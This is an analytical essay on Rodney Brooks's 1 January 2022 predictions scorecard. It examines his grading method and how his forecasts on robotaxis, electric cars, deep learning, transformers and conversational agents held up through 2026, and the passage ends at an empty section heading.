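# Rodney Brooks's predictions scorecard of 1 January 2022

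## The 2018 predictions and how Brooks grades them

Rodney Brooks's predictions scorecard of 1 January 2022 is a blog post in which Brooks, an Australian-born roboticist, graded forecasts he had published four years earlier. The forecasts cover self-driving cars, artificial intelligence and robotics, and human spaceflight, with dates as late as 2050. Brooks promised to review them every New Year's Day until then, when he will have just turned 95. The 2022 post is the fourth review.

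According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Brooks joined the faculty of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1984 and directed its AI Lab from 1997 to 2003. He then led its successor, the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), until 2007. The companies he helped found include Rethink Robotics, Robust.AI and iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He is now chief technology officer of Robust.AI, which makes robots for factories and warehouses (Hiltzik, 2026).

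Brooks published the forecasts in *My Dated Predictions* on 1 January 2018. He complained that people underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after someone has shown that it works. A speakers' agency reposted his opening paragraphs the next day as *Roboticist Rodney Brooks gives his predictions up to 2050*. In them he wrote that having ideas is easy, making them real is hard, and deploying them at scale is harder still. He also complained that pundits, himself included, could say what they liked about AI because they bore no responsibility for being right or wrong. In response, he put dates on his own claims. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, he recalled that he had been writing against a belief that great changes were imminent. People feared that all manual labour would disappear, or hoped for safe roads and a human haven on Mars.

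In the 2022 post, Brooks asked whether he could be unbiased after 45 years in the field and answered "Probably not", adding that perhaps the people who agree with him should discount his views too. He also has a commercial interest in Robust.AI, which carries his latest review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026* (2026), on its website. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), posted in July of that year, he contrasted Robust.AI's robots, which run without remote operators, with the taxis of the self-driving car company Waymo, which call on human help.

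### The three kinds of claim and the colours

Each prediction takes one of three forms, or combines two of them.

| Form | What it asserts | Example from 2018 | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| NET ("no earlier than") | The event will not happen before the stated year | Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales: NET 2027 | The event comes early |
| BY | The event will have happened by the end of the stated year | A private company next flies people on a suborbital flight, one that reaches space without circling the Earth: BY 2018 | The year ends without the event |
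| NIML ("not in my lifetime") | The event will not happen before 1 January 2050 | A robot understands the existence of humans as a six-year-old does | The event comes before 2050 |
| NET and BY together | The event will fall inside a window | A major city bans parking and human-driven cars from a sizeable area: NET 2027, BY 2031 | The event comes too early or too late |

Of the 43 predictions in the tables, only nine contain a BY date. Thirty-three contain just NET or NIML claims, and the remaining one, about conversational agents, has a NET date and an unlabeled "2025".

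This imbalance matters because a NET claim comes true if nothing happens. "NET 2027" means only that electric cars will not reach 30% of sales before 2027, so the prediction would hold even if they never did. A NET claim can be wrong only if the event happens early, which would make the prediction too pessimistic. The same is true of NIML claims. A BY claim can be wrong only by being too optimistic.

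Brooks records the outcome of each prediction by colouring its date. Green means the prediction was accurate. He coloured the suborbital flight green because Virgin Galactic made one on 13 December 2018. Red means he was too pessimistic, and the darker of two blues means he was too optimistic, as when a BY year passes without the event. He had marked no prediction as too optimistic by January 2022, and marked the first a year later (Brooks 2023). Light blue means that a NET date proved correct but the event still hasn't happened years later. He first used it in the 2022 post, for his prediction that no public freeway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021.

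Brooks gives a light blue grade when a claim held but the event did not follow the date as soon as he had expected. He did not write that expectation down, and he does not say how long he waits before applying the grade. He marked the freeway lane forecast light blue one year after its date arrived. Another forecast put the first few handfuls of paying suborbital passengers no earlier than 2020. Two years later, by his own count, only six people had paid, but he did not mark that date light blue.

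The green grade has a related weakness. A NET date turns green as soon as its year begins without the event having happened, whether the event is one year away or fifty. Brooks sums up green as meaning that he got things "exactly right", which is fair for a BY date or for a window that the event falls into, but not for a NET date alone.

### The grades before 2022

In the first review, *Predictions Scorecard* (2019), Brooks counted five green predictions and none of any other colour, and joked that there was only one direction to go from there. Applying his rule to that year's tables gives the same number. Two of the five concerned criticism of deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks that has dominated AI since 2012. He had predicted that academics would be discussing its limits by 2017 and the technical press by 2018. The 2017 date had already passed when he published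 the prediction, and he commented at the time that the discussion was already happening. The other three were about spaceflight.

The next review, Brooks (2020), added no green grades, but Brooks wrote that he worried one dated prediction, which he would not name, might be too pessimistic.

*Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (2021) contains the only red grade before 2022. In 2018 Brooks had predicted that venture capitalists would take until at least 2021 to realize that an investment needs more than "X + Deep Learning", his shorthand for a business plan that adds deep learning to an existing product. In January 2021 he judged that many of them had already seen through the hype and were looking at fundamentals. He blamed his mistake on frustration with investors and called it "stupid of me".

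Brooks deserves credit for marking himself down, though the admission is mild, since his stated mistake was underestimating how fast other people would come to share his doubts about deep learning. He named no investor and gave no supporting figures. He had also warned in 2018 that no one would be able to tell exactly when the change came, which makes this one of the hardest predictions on the list to grade.

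In the same review, Brooks refused to let other forecasters blame missed dates on Covid. His predictions, he wrote, are about the unexpected having a bigger impact than other forecasters allow for, and a pandemic is one more unexpected thing. He applied the same standard to himself in July 2026, when he conceded that he had been too optimistic in expecting more than one suborbital tourist flight a week by 2026, even though the immediate cause of the miss was a change of plan at the rocket company Blue Origin that he could hardly have foreseen.

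### The post of 1 January 2022

The 2022 scorecard reprints the three tables with their 2018 wording and dates and the comments from earlier years. It adds twelve new comments: four on cars, three on AI and robotics, and five on space. Long passages of argument surround the tables. Brooks chose the arrival of space tourism as the biggest news of the year.

Critics had called Brooks a pessimist in 2018, while he had thought of himself as a realist. Near the top of the 2022 scorecard, he wrote that he was starting to think the hype had affected him too and that some of his predictions were "overly optimistic". He now expected things to go even more slowly than he had thought four years before. He had voiced the same worry in both previous reviews. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), he concluded that the predictions had held up well but that he had been "a little too optimistic"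 overall.

Brooks's verdict that he was too optimistic does not follow from the grades. By January 2022 only one of his predictions had proved literally false, the one about venture capitalists, and it was too pessimistic. None of his BY dates had failed. When he calls himself too optimistic, he is mostly talking about what he expected to happen after his NET dates. Those expectations may well be more interesting to know about a forecaster, but the evidence for them is his own account of what he was thinking in 2018.

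Brooks also miscounts the green grades in the post, giving the number as five, "with no new ones in January 2020". He wrote that sentence for the January 2020 review and left it unchanged in 2021 and 2022. He also left a statement in the 2021 key that there were no red dates, although he had just admitted in the table below it that he had been too pessimistic. In January 2023 he counted 14 green predictions, four of them new, so there must have been ten in January 2022.

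Applying his rule to the 2022 tables also gives ten correct predictions: one on cars, four on AI and five on space. The old sentence gave only half that number, but ten is less impressive than it sounds. Five of the predictions passed because something had not happened, such as the launch of a robotaxi service (taxis with no human driver on board) in a major US city. For another three, Brooks had to judge the tone of what academics and journalists were writing about deep learning. Only two came true through an event that anybody could check: Virgin Galactic's crewed suborbital flight in 2018 and SpaceX's first crewed flight to orbit in 2020.

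### Marking one's own work

Readers have objected to the method for years. A January 2025 Hacker News discussion of that year's review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01*, collects most of the complaints. One commenter wanted the predictions moved to a third-party platform such as Metaculus, where someone other than the forecaster decides what happened. Another accused Brooks of changing his criteria when events went against him. A third thought many of the NET ("no earlier than") claims were too safe to count as predictions, since a claim that flying cars will be in widespread use no earlier than 2025 could still be right in 2060.

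The lack of an outside judge matters more because others repeat Brooks's verdicts. Hiltzik, writing in the *Los Angeles Times*, quoted Brooks's overall assessment and gave no count of his own, although he asked Waymo for its side of the argument about driverless cars.

Brooks also gave no probabilities for his predictions. If he had put 70% on some and 95% on others, readers could eventually check whether about seven in ten of the 70% group came true. Without probabilities, readers can't tell a NET date he thought barely more likely than not from one he was almost certain of, and he marks both green if they turn out right.

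In January 2025 Brooks added a grade called "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have happened but, in his view, not in the form their promoters promised, typically because people are still helping behind the scenes. The distinction is real, but he drew it seven years into the exercise, and it gives him another grade for events that might otherwise count as a red. In July 2026 he also graded seven predictions before their dates had arrived, because he judged that their outcome was no longer in doubt. That left 19 open.

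In the 2018 post, Brooks said he would try to be very specific because people were bound to claim that things he had ruled out had already happened. Specific dates make predictions easier to score. When the programmer Dan Luu scored the forecasts of well-known futurists, he found most of Alvin Toffler's too vague to score. An outsider could score most of Brooks's list and dispute his individual grades.

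In the reviews from 2019 to 2023, Brooks said that he was leaving the original post unedited, typos included, and he copied the old predictions and comments forward so that readers could compare them with the new verdicts. He has since removed the older comments from the tables, but they are still in the 2023 scorecard. The copying was not perfect, since the first robotaxi prediction has the date 2022 in the reviews through 2021 and the date 2021 in later ones. Readers can also comment under each post. Brooks had written that nobody seemed to be working on dedicated lanes for driverless cars, and a co-founder of Cavnue replied under the 2022 post that the company was.

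Another commenter in the 2025 discussion pointed out that Brooks wrote the NET ("no earlier than") claims in reply to executives who were promising the same things much sooner. In that context, many of them are less safe than they look. SpaceX had said it would land cargo on Mars by 2022, and Brooks said no earlier than 2026. The two claims could not both be right, so Brooks's date would have been informative to a reader in 2018 who had to plan around one of them.

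We can learn little from his share of correct predictions alone. The State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field, also grades its own forecasts, but it makes roughly ten falsifiable predictions for the following twelve months. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. Brooks's record of ten green grades and one red looks far better. Most of that difference probably comes from the kind of claim he makes, so a fairer test is to compare each of his dates with the one the industry was giving at the time.

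## Self-driving cars: the verdicts on 2021 and their later revision

The industry's dates for self-driving cars were much earlier than Brooks's. In March 2017 he copied a set of forecasts from a website that collected them. Executives of car makers, parts suppliers and ride-hailing companies had made them over the previous few years. In the January 2022 scorecard, Brooks counted 23 forecasts, 17 of them for 2021 or earlier. Audi's date for full autonomy, for example, had been 2017. He wrote that none of the 17 had come true or was even close.

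The list is not a random sample, because a website about driverless cars had an incentive to collect bold statements. Brooks was also the only judge of the outcomes. But the misses are hard to dispute. Ford had aimed for 2021, but in 2022 it and Volkswagen closed Argo, their self-driving joint venture, after spending $3.6 billion, as Brooks noted a year later. Brooks (2024) wrote that he had expected every forecast to miss its date.

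The missed prediction Brooks enjoyed most came from Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, who said in April 2019 that the company would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Brooks and the investor Kai-Fu Lee agreed on Twitter to eat all the ones that existed at the end of that year. There were none, and Brooks reported in January 2022 that there were still none. In July 2026 he still would not count Tesla's taxis because, he said, each had a human driver on board or in a car following behind.

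### The first robotaxi service

Brooks's first robotaxi prediction was about when a limited service would open in a major US city. The taxis would use only marked stops, and might not run in bad weather or at certain times of day. In January 2022 Brooks called the prediction correct, because the event "still didn't happen in any meaningful way". He added that his date would probably prove "wildly optimistic".

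Waymo's service in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, came closest to being a counterexample. Waymo had carried passengers there with nobody in the driver's seat since 2019, and it opened the service to the public in October 2020. In January 2021 Brooks refused to count it because remote staff still oversaw the cars. A year earlier, he had instead doubted that most Americans would consider Chandler, the 84th largest city in the US, a major one. He also complained that the taxis did not run in the rain, but that objection fails because his own prediction allowed for weather restrictions.

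San Francisco is a major city, but nobody offered the public a driverless ride there in 2021. Waymo's cars had safety drivers, and Brooks pointed out that one driver's hands and knees were visible in the company's promotional video. Cruise, the self-driving company of General Motors (GM), gave its first ride without a safety driver at the start of November 2021. Only Cruise employees could ride, according to a blogger who signs as brad. Brooks noticed that two more employees were talking to the passenger through the car.

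The verdict therefore depends on Chandler. It holds if Chandler is not a "major US city" or if its taxis are not "driverless". The first argument is stronger. Chandler has about a quarter of a million people and is far less dense than the cities where taxis make most of their money, although a reader who treats the whole Phoenix area as one city could disagree.

"Driverless" is harder to define. In a January 2019 comment, which Brooks reprinted in later reviews, he defined it as having no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". That definition still allows someone to watch a car remotely or advise it when it gets stuck, since neither is operating it. Two years later Brooks published nine questions that reporters should ask about any supposedly driverless car. One set a much stricter test than the 2019 definition, asking whether a remote person could intervene in any way,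 even just by ordering the car to stop or giving it a point to drive to.

Brooks could have made a third argument, since his 2018 post said that his milestones were about "viable sustainable businesses", not demonstrations. Waymo gave so few rides in Chandler that he thought the service must be losing a great deal of money. So the grade looks right to me on balance, but his January 2021 comment, a flat "No, not, no", was too dismissive of a service that the public could already use.

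### A date that changed

The robotaxi prediction is the only one whose date changed, from NET 2022 in 2018 to NET 2021 in the 2022 scorecard. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that he had not changed any text since 2018 in the first three columns of the tables, which include the date. The change is most likely a copying error, because the freeway lane prediction two rows above is dated NET 2021, and Brooks graded the robotaxi prediction in January 2022, when a NET 2022 prediction could first be confirmed.

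On Brooks's reading of events, the prediction is correct with either date. If a service had opened in San Francisco in mid-2021, though, it would have falsified NET 2022 but not NET 2021, so the new date made the prediction slightly safer.

It also hides how good the original forecast was. In 2022, about six months after Brooks worried that he had been wildly optimistic, Cruise began charging the public for rides at night, in good weather, in part of San Francisco. Apart from the marked stops, this was very nearly the service he had described, and it arrived in the first year his original date allowed.

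### Lanes, garages and deliveries

Brooks had expected cities to adapt their roads to driverless cars. In 2018 he predicted that the first freeway lane reserved for them would be the left lane of Highway 101 between San Francisco and Silicon Valley. In January 2022 he reported that workers were rebuilding the left lanes as toll lanes, with nothing to help driverless cars. He changed his verdict on the prediction from correct to too optimistic.

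A National Automated Highway System Consortium had already worked on the idea in 1997, but Brooks thinks such projects disappeared once companies promised cars that needed no outside help. He had made the same assumption about garages where drivers would leave their cars at the entrance and the cars would park themselves. He predicted that these would arrive no earlier than 2023, and in January 2022 he called the prediction "pretty safe" because he saw no progress.

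Brooks then asked whether he deserved any credit for predicting that things would not happen when nobody was working on them. I don't think he deserves much. He predicted the outcome correctly but for the wrong reason, since he thought the engineering and construction would take a few years, and in fact hardly anyone tried. He also applied this lesson inconsistently. He downgraded his freeway lane prediction, but a year later he called the garage prediction correct without qualification, even though he thought that Tesla's software was probably already good enough and that no one was pursuing the idea.

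The fourth comment was on driverless vehicles delivering packages in a very restricted part of a major US city, which Brooks had also predicted for no earlier than 2023. He wrote that no vehicles were delivering packages anywhere, only some food robots on campuses, and that he saw no sign of this changing in 2022.

This was too sweeping. In his previous review, Brooks had mentioned Nuro, which makes small delivery vehicles with no room for a person, as the one company that said it had tested driverless vehicles on California roads without a chase car. In April 2021 the pizza chain Domino's announced deliveries by Nuro's vehicles to selected customers in one neighbourhood of Houston. Houston is a major city and one neighbourhood is a very restricted area, so if pizza delivery counts as package delivery, the event came almost two years early and the prediction was too pessimistic.

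In January 2023 Brooks graded the prediction correct and cited Amazon's decision to shut down its own project for driverless home delivery. He didn't argue that a pizza is not a package, or that a trial with selected customers is not a sustainable business. The second argument would have been better, because he had made a sustainable business a condition in 2018.

### How "driverless" changed after 2021

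*No front seat occupants; adventures in autonomous ride services* (Brooks, 2022) describes three rides Brooks took on the night of 26 May 2022 in Cruise cars with nobody in the front seats. The service ran from 10:30pm to 5am and did not cover the busiest parts of San Francisco. His first ride took 4.8 miles to reach a place 2.5 miles away, mostly on empty streets. For the third, the car stopped beside a construction site and did not respond to his waving, so he had to walk along a traffic lane to reach it. He concluded that Cruise's product was good enough for some places, such as a large retirement community, but that he would not choose it over Uber.

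In January 2023 Brooks called these rides "truly driverless" and congratulated Cruise. He noted that the company had only about 32 cars and was losing $5 million a day.

Brooks took this back a year later. In October 2023 a Cruise car had run over a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, then dragged the person twenty feet while trying to pull over. California suspended the company's driverless operations. The *New York Times* then reported that Cruise employed 1.5 operations workers per vehicle and that staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied that its cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time. He said the cars often requested help before it was clear they needed it, and resolved many of the requests before a human looked. He added that the staffing figure probably included people who cleaned and charged the cars.

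Brooks treated this as conclusive and wrote, "THIS IS NOT DRIVERLESS". He assumed Waymo worked the same way unless it clearly stated otherwise, and said he was embarrassed to have been fooled.

His surprise is odd, because he already knew that humans helped the cars and learned only in late 2023 how often they did. In January 2021 Brooks had reported that a remote employee monitored every Cruise test car, and he had based his case against Waymo on its remote overseers. In his account of the 2022 rides, he mentioned that a friend's Cruise car had got stuck three days earlier, and that Cruise had spoken to the friend through the car and sent people to rescue it.

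Brooks also misstated the figure at least once, writing in another post that operators intervened in almost 5 percent of rides. Vogt's 2–4% was a share of driving time. If cars asked for help every 2.5 to 5 miles, a typical ride of nearly five miles, like Brooks's first, would have included at least one request.

### Waymo and the prediction for 2032

In 2018 Brooks also predicted that a more demanding service, driverless taxis with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points in a major US city, would come no earlier than 2032, even in a restricted area. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. Waymo told its customers that it had given four million rides in 2024.

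Brooks did not mark the prediction as too pessimistic, because people were still involved and the cars were less flexible than human drivers about where they stopped. A Waymo sometimes dropped him half a block from his house in the rain. In the same review, he created the "hemming and hawing" grade for predictions like this one.

Readers have accused Brooks of moving the goalposts, and he answered the charge most fully in July 2026. He argued that when companies promised self-driving taxis, they meant cars that would drive themselves, and that Waymo has delivered something else. He described three groups of people who support its cars. Customer agents talk to passengers. Remote staff give the cars instructions, such as to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. Gig workers go out to fix small problems, such as a door that a passenger has left open.

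A driverless taxi was meant to save the driver's wages, so a service that needs many human helpers has not delivered what investors paid for. Brooks cited reports that people sent instructions to robotaxis once every one to two miles. He added that these staff advise the cars and do not steer or brake.

Waymo confirmed part of this after a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when its cars blocked intersections across the city. Brooks quoted the company's statement that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a human to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up. The incident supports both sides, because the cars got through thousands of unlit junctions but stopped traffic when too few human answers came.

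Brooks later weakened his defence in the July 2026 post. There he graded his prediction that driverless taxis would reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities no earlier than 2028. He wrote that he had meant "really driverless", but the world had changed, so he would now count services like Waymo's in which a remote human can intervene and exclude only those with a safety driver in a front seat. He then called the prediction correct 18 months early because he did not believe that Waymo could reach 50 cities by the end of 2027.

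The same rule would make the 2032 prediction wrong. If a taxi service can use remote help and still qualify, then Waymo was running one in San Francisco by 2024 and Brooks was too pessimistic by eight years. He could then argue only that Waymo's stopping places are not truly arbitrary, but a difference of half a block is a weak defense for a forecast that missed by so much. He relaxed the rule where he was confident that doing so could not count against him, but not for the 2032 prediction, where it would. The July post does not reopen that prediction either, since Brooks's count of nine open car predictions is correct only if this one is closed.

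By contrast, the relaxed rule does no damage to his verdict on 2021, as long as Chandler is not a major city.

Waymo has grown quickly since. Brooks said it operated in five major cities in 2025 and expected ten by the end of 2026. It had passed ten by September, when it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, counted 13 metropolitan areas and cited Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles, more than 500 in Phoenix and only dozens in Denver.

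Some of the new services began with riders from a waiting list. In October, Waymo let anyone hail a car in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, according to its *From the road* (2026). Later that month, it was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage across five areas, Lambert (2026) reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.

State data give the best measure of use. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The service is clearly past the demonstration stage, but nearly half the miles were driven without a passenger, so it may not yet be a good business. Brooks also noted that Waymo pulled back from freeways in May 2026 after safety incidents, and that its cars contributed to hours of gridlock in San Francisco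 on 4 July.

No rival is close. GM shut Cruise down in December 2024. Amazon's Zoox had small service areas in two cities in 2025, and in July 2026 Brooks said its San Francisco service was still not really open to the public.

His forecast about 50 cities will probably hold, but by a thinner margin than he assumed. He argued that Waymo could not double in 2026 and then grow fivefold in 2027, but from 14 cities it would need to grow only about three and a half times to reach 50. The count also depends on what qualifies as a city. The 2018 wording was "50 of the 100 biggest US cities", and Chandler, which was too small to be a major city in 2020, was one of the hundred by Brooks's own figures.

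### Electric cars

Brooks also predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027. In 2021, someone cited this as proof that he was a pessimist whose views on self-driving cars could be ignored. Brooks replied that the share had been 1.7% in 2020, up from 1.4% in 2019, and would have to double four times in seven years.

To rise from 1.7% to 30% in seven years, the share would have to grow by about 51% a year, since the seventh root of 30/1.7 is about 1.51. It had grown by 21% in the year before. The table compares steady 51% growth with the shares Brooks reported in later reviews.

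| Year | Share needed for 30% in 2027 | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 2021 | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| 2022 | 3.9% | 5.8% |
| 2023 | 5.8% | 7.2% |
| 2024 | 8.8% | 7.3% to 8.9% in the first three quarters |
| 2025 | 13.2% | under 8.5% |
| 2026 | 19.9% | – |
| 2027 | 30% | – |

For three years sales were above the path, which for a while seemed to support the critic. In January 2023 Brooks calculated that growth of 50% a year would bring the share to 30% in 2026, a year earlier than he had predicted was possible. Then growth slowed sharply. By January 2025 Brooks thought he had been "way too optimistic", which is true of his expectations but not of the NET claim.

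The share reached a record 10.5% in the third quarter of 2025, as buyers hurried to use federal subsidies before they ended, and then fell. In July 2026 Brooks graded the prediction correct, six months before its date. It would have been wrong only if the share had more than tripled from 2025 to 2026, and manufacturers were cutting production.

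## AI and robotics: what Brooks said about deep learning in 2021 and how it held up

In January 2022, Brooks still thought that people greatly overrated deep learning. He reversed none of his earlier verdicts on AI, though he did change his mind about freeway lanes.

Brooks added comments to only three of his AI and robotics predictions. He had expected a "next big thing" beyond deep learning to emerge between 2023 and 2027. He had given 2022 as the earliest year the press and researchers would stop treating the Turing Test and Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics as measures of progress. He had predicted that the first lab demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home would come no earlier than 2026.

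Brooks had already graded his predictions that deep learning would get bad press. The most doubtful grade was for his prediction that, by 2020, the popular press would start running stories that the era of deep learning was over. In January 2020 he judged that reporters were not quite saying so. A year later he marked the prediction correct, citing an article in *The Economist* about a growing understanding of AI's limitations, which is a much weaker claim than that the era of deep learning was over.

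### The candidates

Brooks predicted a next big thing because AI researchers had always moved on to a new favourite approach. Neural networks had been the favourite three times, and heuristic search, constraint programming and Bayesian inference had also been favourites. In 2018 he added that someone was already working on the successor and that papers about it already existed. He also expected many claims to the title before 2023, but wrote that none would prove correct.

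In January 2021, Brooks was scathing about GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI had released in 2020 and that many people considered momentous. He borrowed a comparison with a ouija board, in which people see what they wish, and predicted that the model's "random rants" would keep it out of any serious product.

He also argued that the idea behind GPT-3 was old. In 1956 Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had described a machine that could pass for a thinking one by looking up a stored response to every possible input. Brooks thought GPT-3 was the same kind of machine running on a bigger computer. A reader objected in the comments that training such a network is the hard part.

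Simple arithmetic is also evidence against the comparison. GPT-3 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 word fragments, so there are 50,000²⁰, or roughly 10⁹⁴, possible inputs of 20 fragments. The model has 175 billion adjustable numbers, fewer than 10¹². It cannot store a response to each input, so it has to compute replies to text that nobody has written before.

The forecast about products failed quickly. In January 2022 Brooks himself complained that language models stole code and had created life-threatening dangers in consumer products. Both were serious faults in products that companies were already selling.

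By then he had three candidates in mind for the next big thing: transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3; foundation models, large trained models that developers adapt to particular uses; and unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from data without human labels. He saw all three as derivatives of deep learning. If the field produced nothing else, he wrote, he would be terribly disappointed and would "probably have to give myself a bad grade".

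### How a transformer works

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer et al., 2017) introduced the transformer. A transformer language model splits text into fragments called tokens and turns each one into a list of numbers, or vector, that also encodes the token's position. The vectors then pass through many layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates each vector with information from other tokens, and a small neural network then processes each vector separately.

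For the attention step, the network computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from each token. It compares each token's query with the keys of the tokens available to it, giving each key a score. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. In symbols, the result is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in each key. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total.

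Suppose the text so far is "The keys to the cabinet". At the last word, the scores might be 3 for "keys" and 1 for "cabinet", with the other words' scores low enough to ignore. The weights are then about 0.88 and 0.12, since e³ is 20.1 and e¹ is 2.7. Most of the information comes from "keys", which makes "are" more likely than "is" as the next word. After the last layer, the network gives a probability for every possible next token. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

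In January 2022 Brooks called transformers "a front end to deep learning" that lets it handle sequential data instead of all the input at once. Both parts of this description are wrong. A transformer is itself a deep network, not a step that prepares data for one. GPT-3, for example, has 96 transformer layers, all trained together. Older recurrent networks could already handle sequences, one word at a time. The transformer's great advantage was that it could process every position in a training passage at once, which suits the chips used for training.

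Brooks gave a better description of transformers three years later, when he reproduced the diagram from the 2017 paper and explained it as many layers of simple artificial neurons, connected in a new way. The correction matters to his grade because, if transformers were only a front end, a language model might count as deep learning plus something else.

### Labels and objects

Brooks's doubts applied regardless of the details of any network. In the 2022 scorecard, he wrote that AI was probably a few hundred years away from where most people thought it was. He attributed the difficulty to the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols inside a machine come to mean things in the world outside it.

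Early AI programs represented the world with symbols such as CUP and TABLE, and their designers assumed that someone would later build a perception system to supply those symbols. Brooks explained that in the programming language Lisp, a symbol is essentially an address in memory, along with some descriptions in terms of other symbols. A dictionary also defines words by other words, but its readers have handled cups, and the program has no comparable experience.

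Brooks said that deep learning had solved only the labelling of objects in images, although many people thought it had solved more. In his words, "It gives good label, and it gives poor object." A network can attach the word "cup" to a picture without representing the cup as a thing that persists, has a back and could fall off the table.

A reader commenting on the post cited research that found image classifiers could identify what a picture showed from a small fraction of its pixels, often near the border. In one widely used dataset, the pizzas sat on wooden tables, and networks learned to recognize pizza from the wood. The reader was not fully convinced by the experiments, but the example fits Brooks's distinction well.

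Brooks recommended *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, for a possible way forward. Smith uses "registration" to mean a relationship that a mind maintains with an object even as its view of the object and the context change. For example, someone who turns away from a cup and looks back from across the room still takes it to be the same cup. Brooks thought AI might need something like this, though he admitted the concept was hard to grasp and would be harder to build.

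He also suspected that the idea of thinking as computation had misled researchers, and he expected almost no one to agree. He did not say what a system without grounding would be unable to do, so readers in 2022 could not use his argument to judge how far language models would get.

### Claiming the next big thing

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and large language models soon dominated AI. Brooks did not immediately recognize them as what he had predicted. In January 2023 he wrote that lots of people were converging on neuro-symbolic AI, which combines deep networks with explicit symbols. He cited a new journal on the subject and detected "a whiff of possibility", but did not think the approach would last.

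A year later Brooks decided that the next big thing was clearly large language models, and he repeated the claim in the next two scorecards. In the 2025 scorecard he argued that the models had become the big thing in 2023, the first year of his window, and that the key paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, was already published when he made the prediction. In January 2026 he admitted that he had been lucky with the date and had no idea at the time that the next big thing would be language models.

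Those points are true, but they do not address the words "beyond deep learning". In the 2026 scorecard, Brooks described language models as built on the same sorts of networks, with many more layers. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks (2026) again put them in the same line of research, tracing it from the model neuron of 1943 through the deep learning breakthrough of 2012 to today's language models. He called it "sixty years in the research making".

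Brooks came closest to an answer in January 2023, when he wrote that ChatGPT had "a lot more mechanism" than a plain deep network and might even count as neuro-symbolic. It does have some added mechanism, since a program chooses each token and feeds it back into the network, and OpenAI used human ratings to tune the model's answers. But nearly all of ChatGPT's ability comes from the deep network, and the tuning adjusts that same network.

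Brooks fares worse by his own standard from January 2022. Large language models are transformers that learn from unlabelled text and serve as foundation models, so they combine all three candidates that he said would earn him a bad grade. He had warned that he would revert to being "a grumpy old man" if foundation models became the next big thing. GPT-3's admirers had made their claim in 2020, so if language models are the next big thing, Brooks was also wrong to say that no claim from before 2023 would pan out.

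The prediction can be read more kindly, because in the 2022 scorecard Brooks paraphrased it as being about what would replace deep learning as the "hot topic" in AI. That forecast of fashion came true, and the timing was very good. The prediction has not yet come true as a forecast of a new technique, but his window runs to the end of 2027, so he would have done better to leave it open.

### Conversation, memory and the Turing Test

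Brooks had long wished that people would stop using the Turing Test or Asimov's laws to judge progress. In the Turing Test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Asimov's laws come from fiction and require robots not to harm people, to obey them and to protect themselves. In January 2022 Brooks thought the serious technical press was about to stop using either as a measure and named 2022 "the switchover year", then asked whether he was guilty of confirmation bias.

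By then, the change could no longer happen before his NET ("no earlier than") date. In January 2023 Brooks noted that coverage of ChatGPT didn't mention the Turing Test, and that ChatGPT's performance, though inconsistent, went "way past the old comparisons". He later cited a story in *Nature* and declared that the change had happened. Neither comment mentions Asimov's laws.

The test seems to have lost its interest mainly because machines had become so good at conversation, which was probably not the reason Brooks had hoped for. He wanted people to see that a machine could pass the test without being intelligent, and in 2022 he had said that language models could fool "an awful lot of the people an awful lot of the time".

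That also bears on another prediction, which Brooks did not comment on in 2022. He had forecast a conversational agent that carries long-term context and does not easily fall into recognizable, repeated patterns. He expected a lab demonstration no earlier than 2023 and gave 2025 as the date for deployed systems. In January 2023 he saw no sign that anyone had connected ChatGPT to speech, or that it understood its history with individual users. A year later it had a voice, and he thought it had met the condition of avoiding repeated patterns. But it remembered nothing beyond the text of the current conversation.

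Companies have since added memory to their chatbots. In *AI predictions 2025 report card*, the newsletter writer dantaylorwatt quoted a summary by the chatbot Claude, which said that OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory to all conversations in April 2025 and that xAI and Microsoft added memory to their own assistants. In the same piece, Google's Gemini called the "amnesiac assistant" effectively a thing of the past. Chatbots are not ideal judges of this, but the new features were real. Such features typically save notes or search old conversations and add the relevant text to the model's input, without changing the model's weights.

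In January 2026 Brooks concluded that he had been too optimistic. He thought a proper agent would need some form of episodic memory and probably continuous updating of the model, and should talk as if it understood people's emotions and expectations. This was a harder test than his 2018 prediction, which required only long-term context. ChatGPT had a version of that in 2025, the year he had named, so he was probably too hard on himself here, although he was too generous to himself about the next big thing.

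### What language models can do in late 2026

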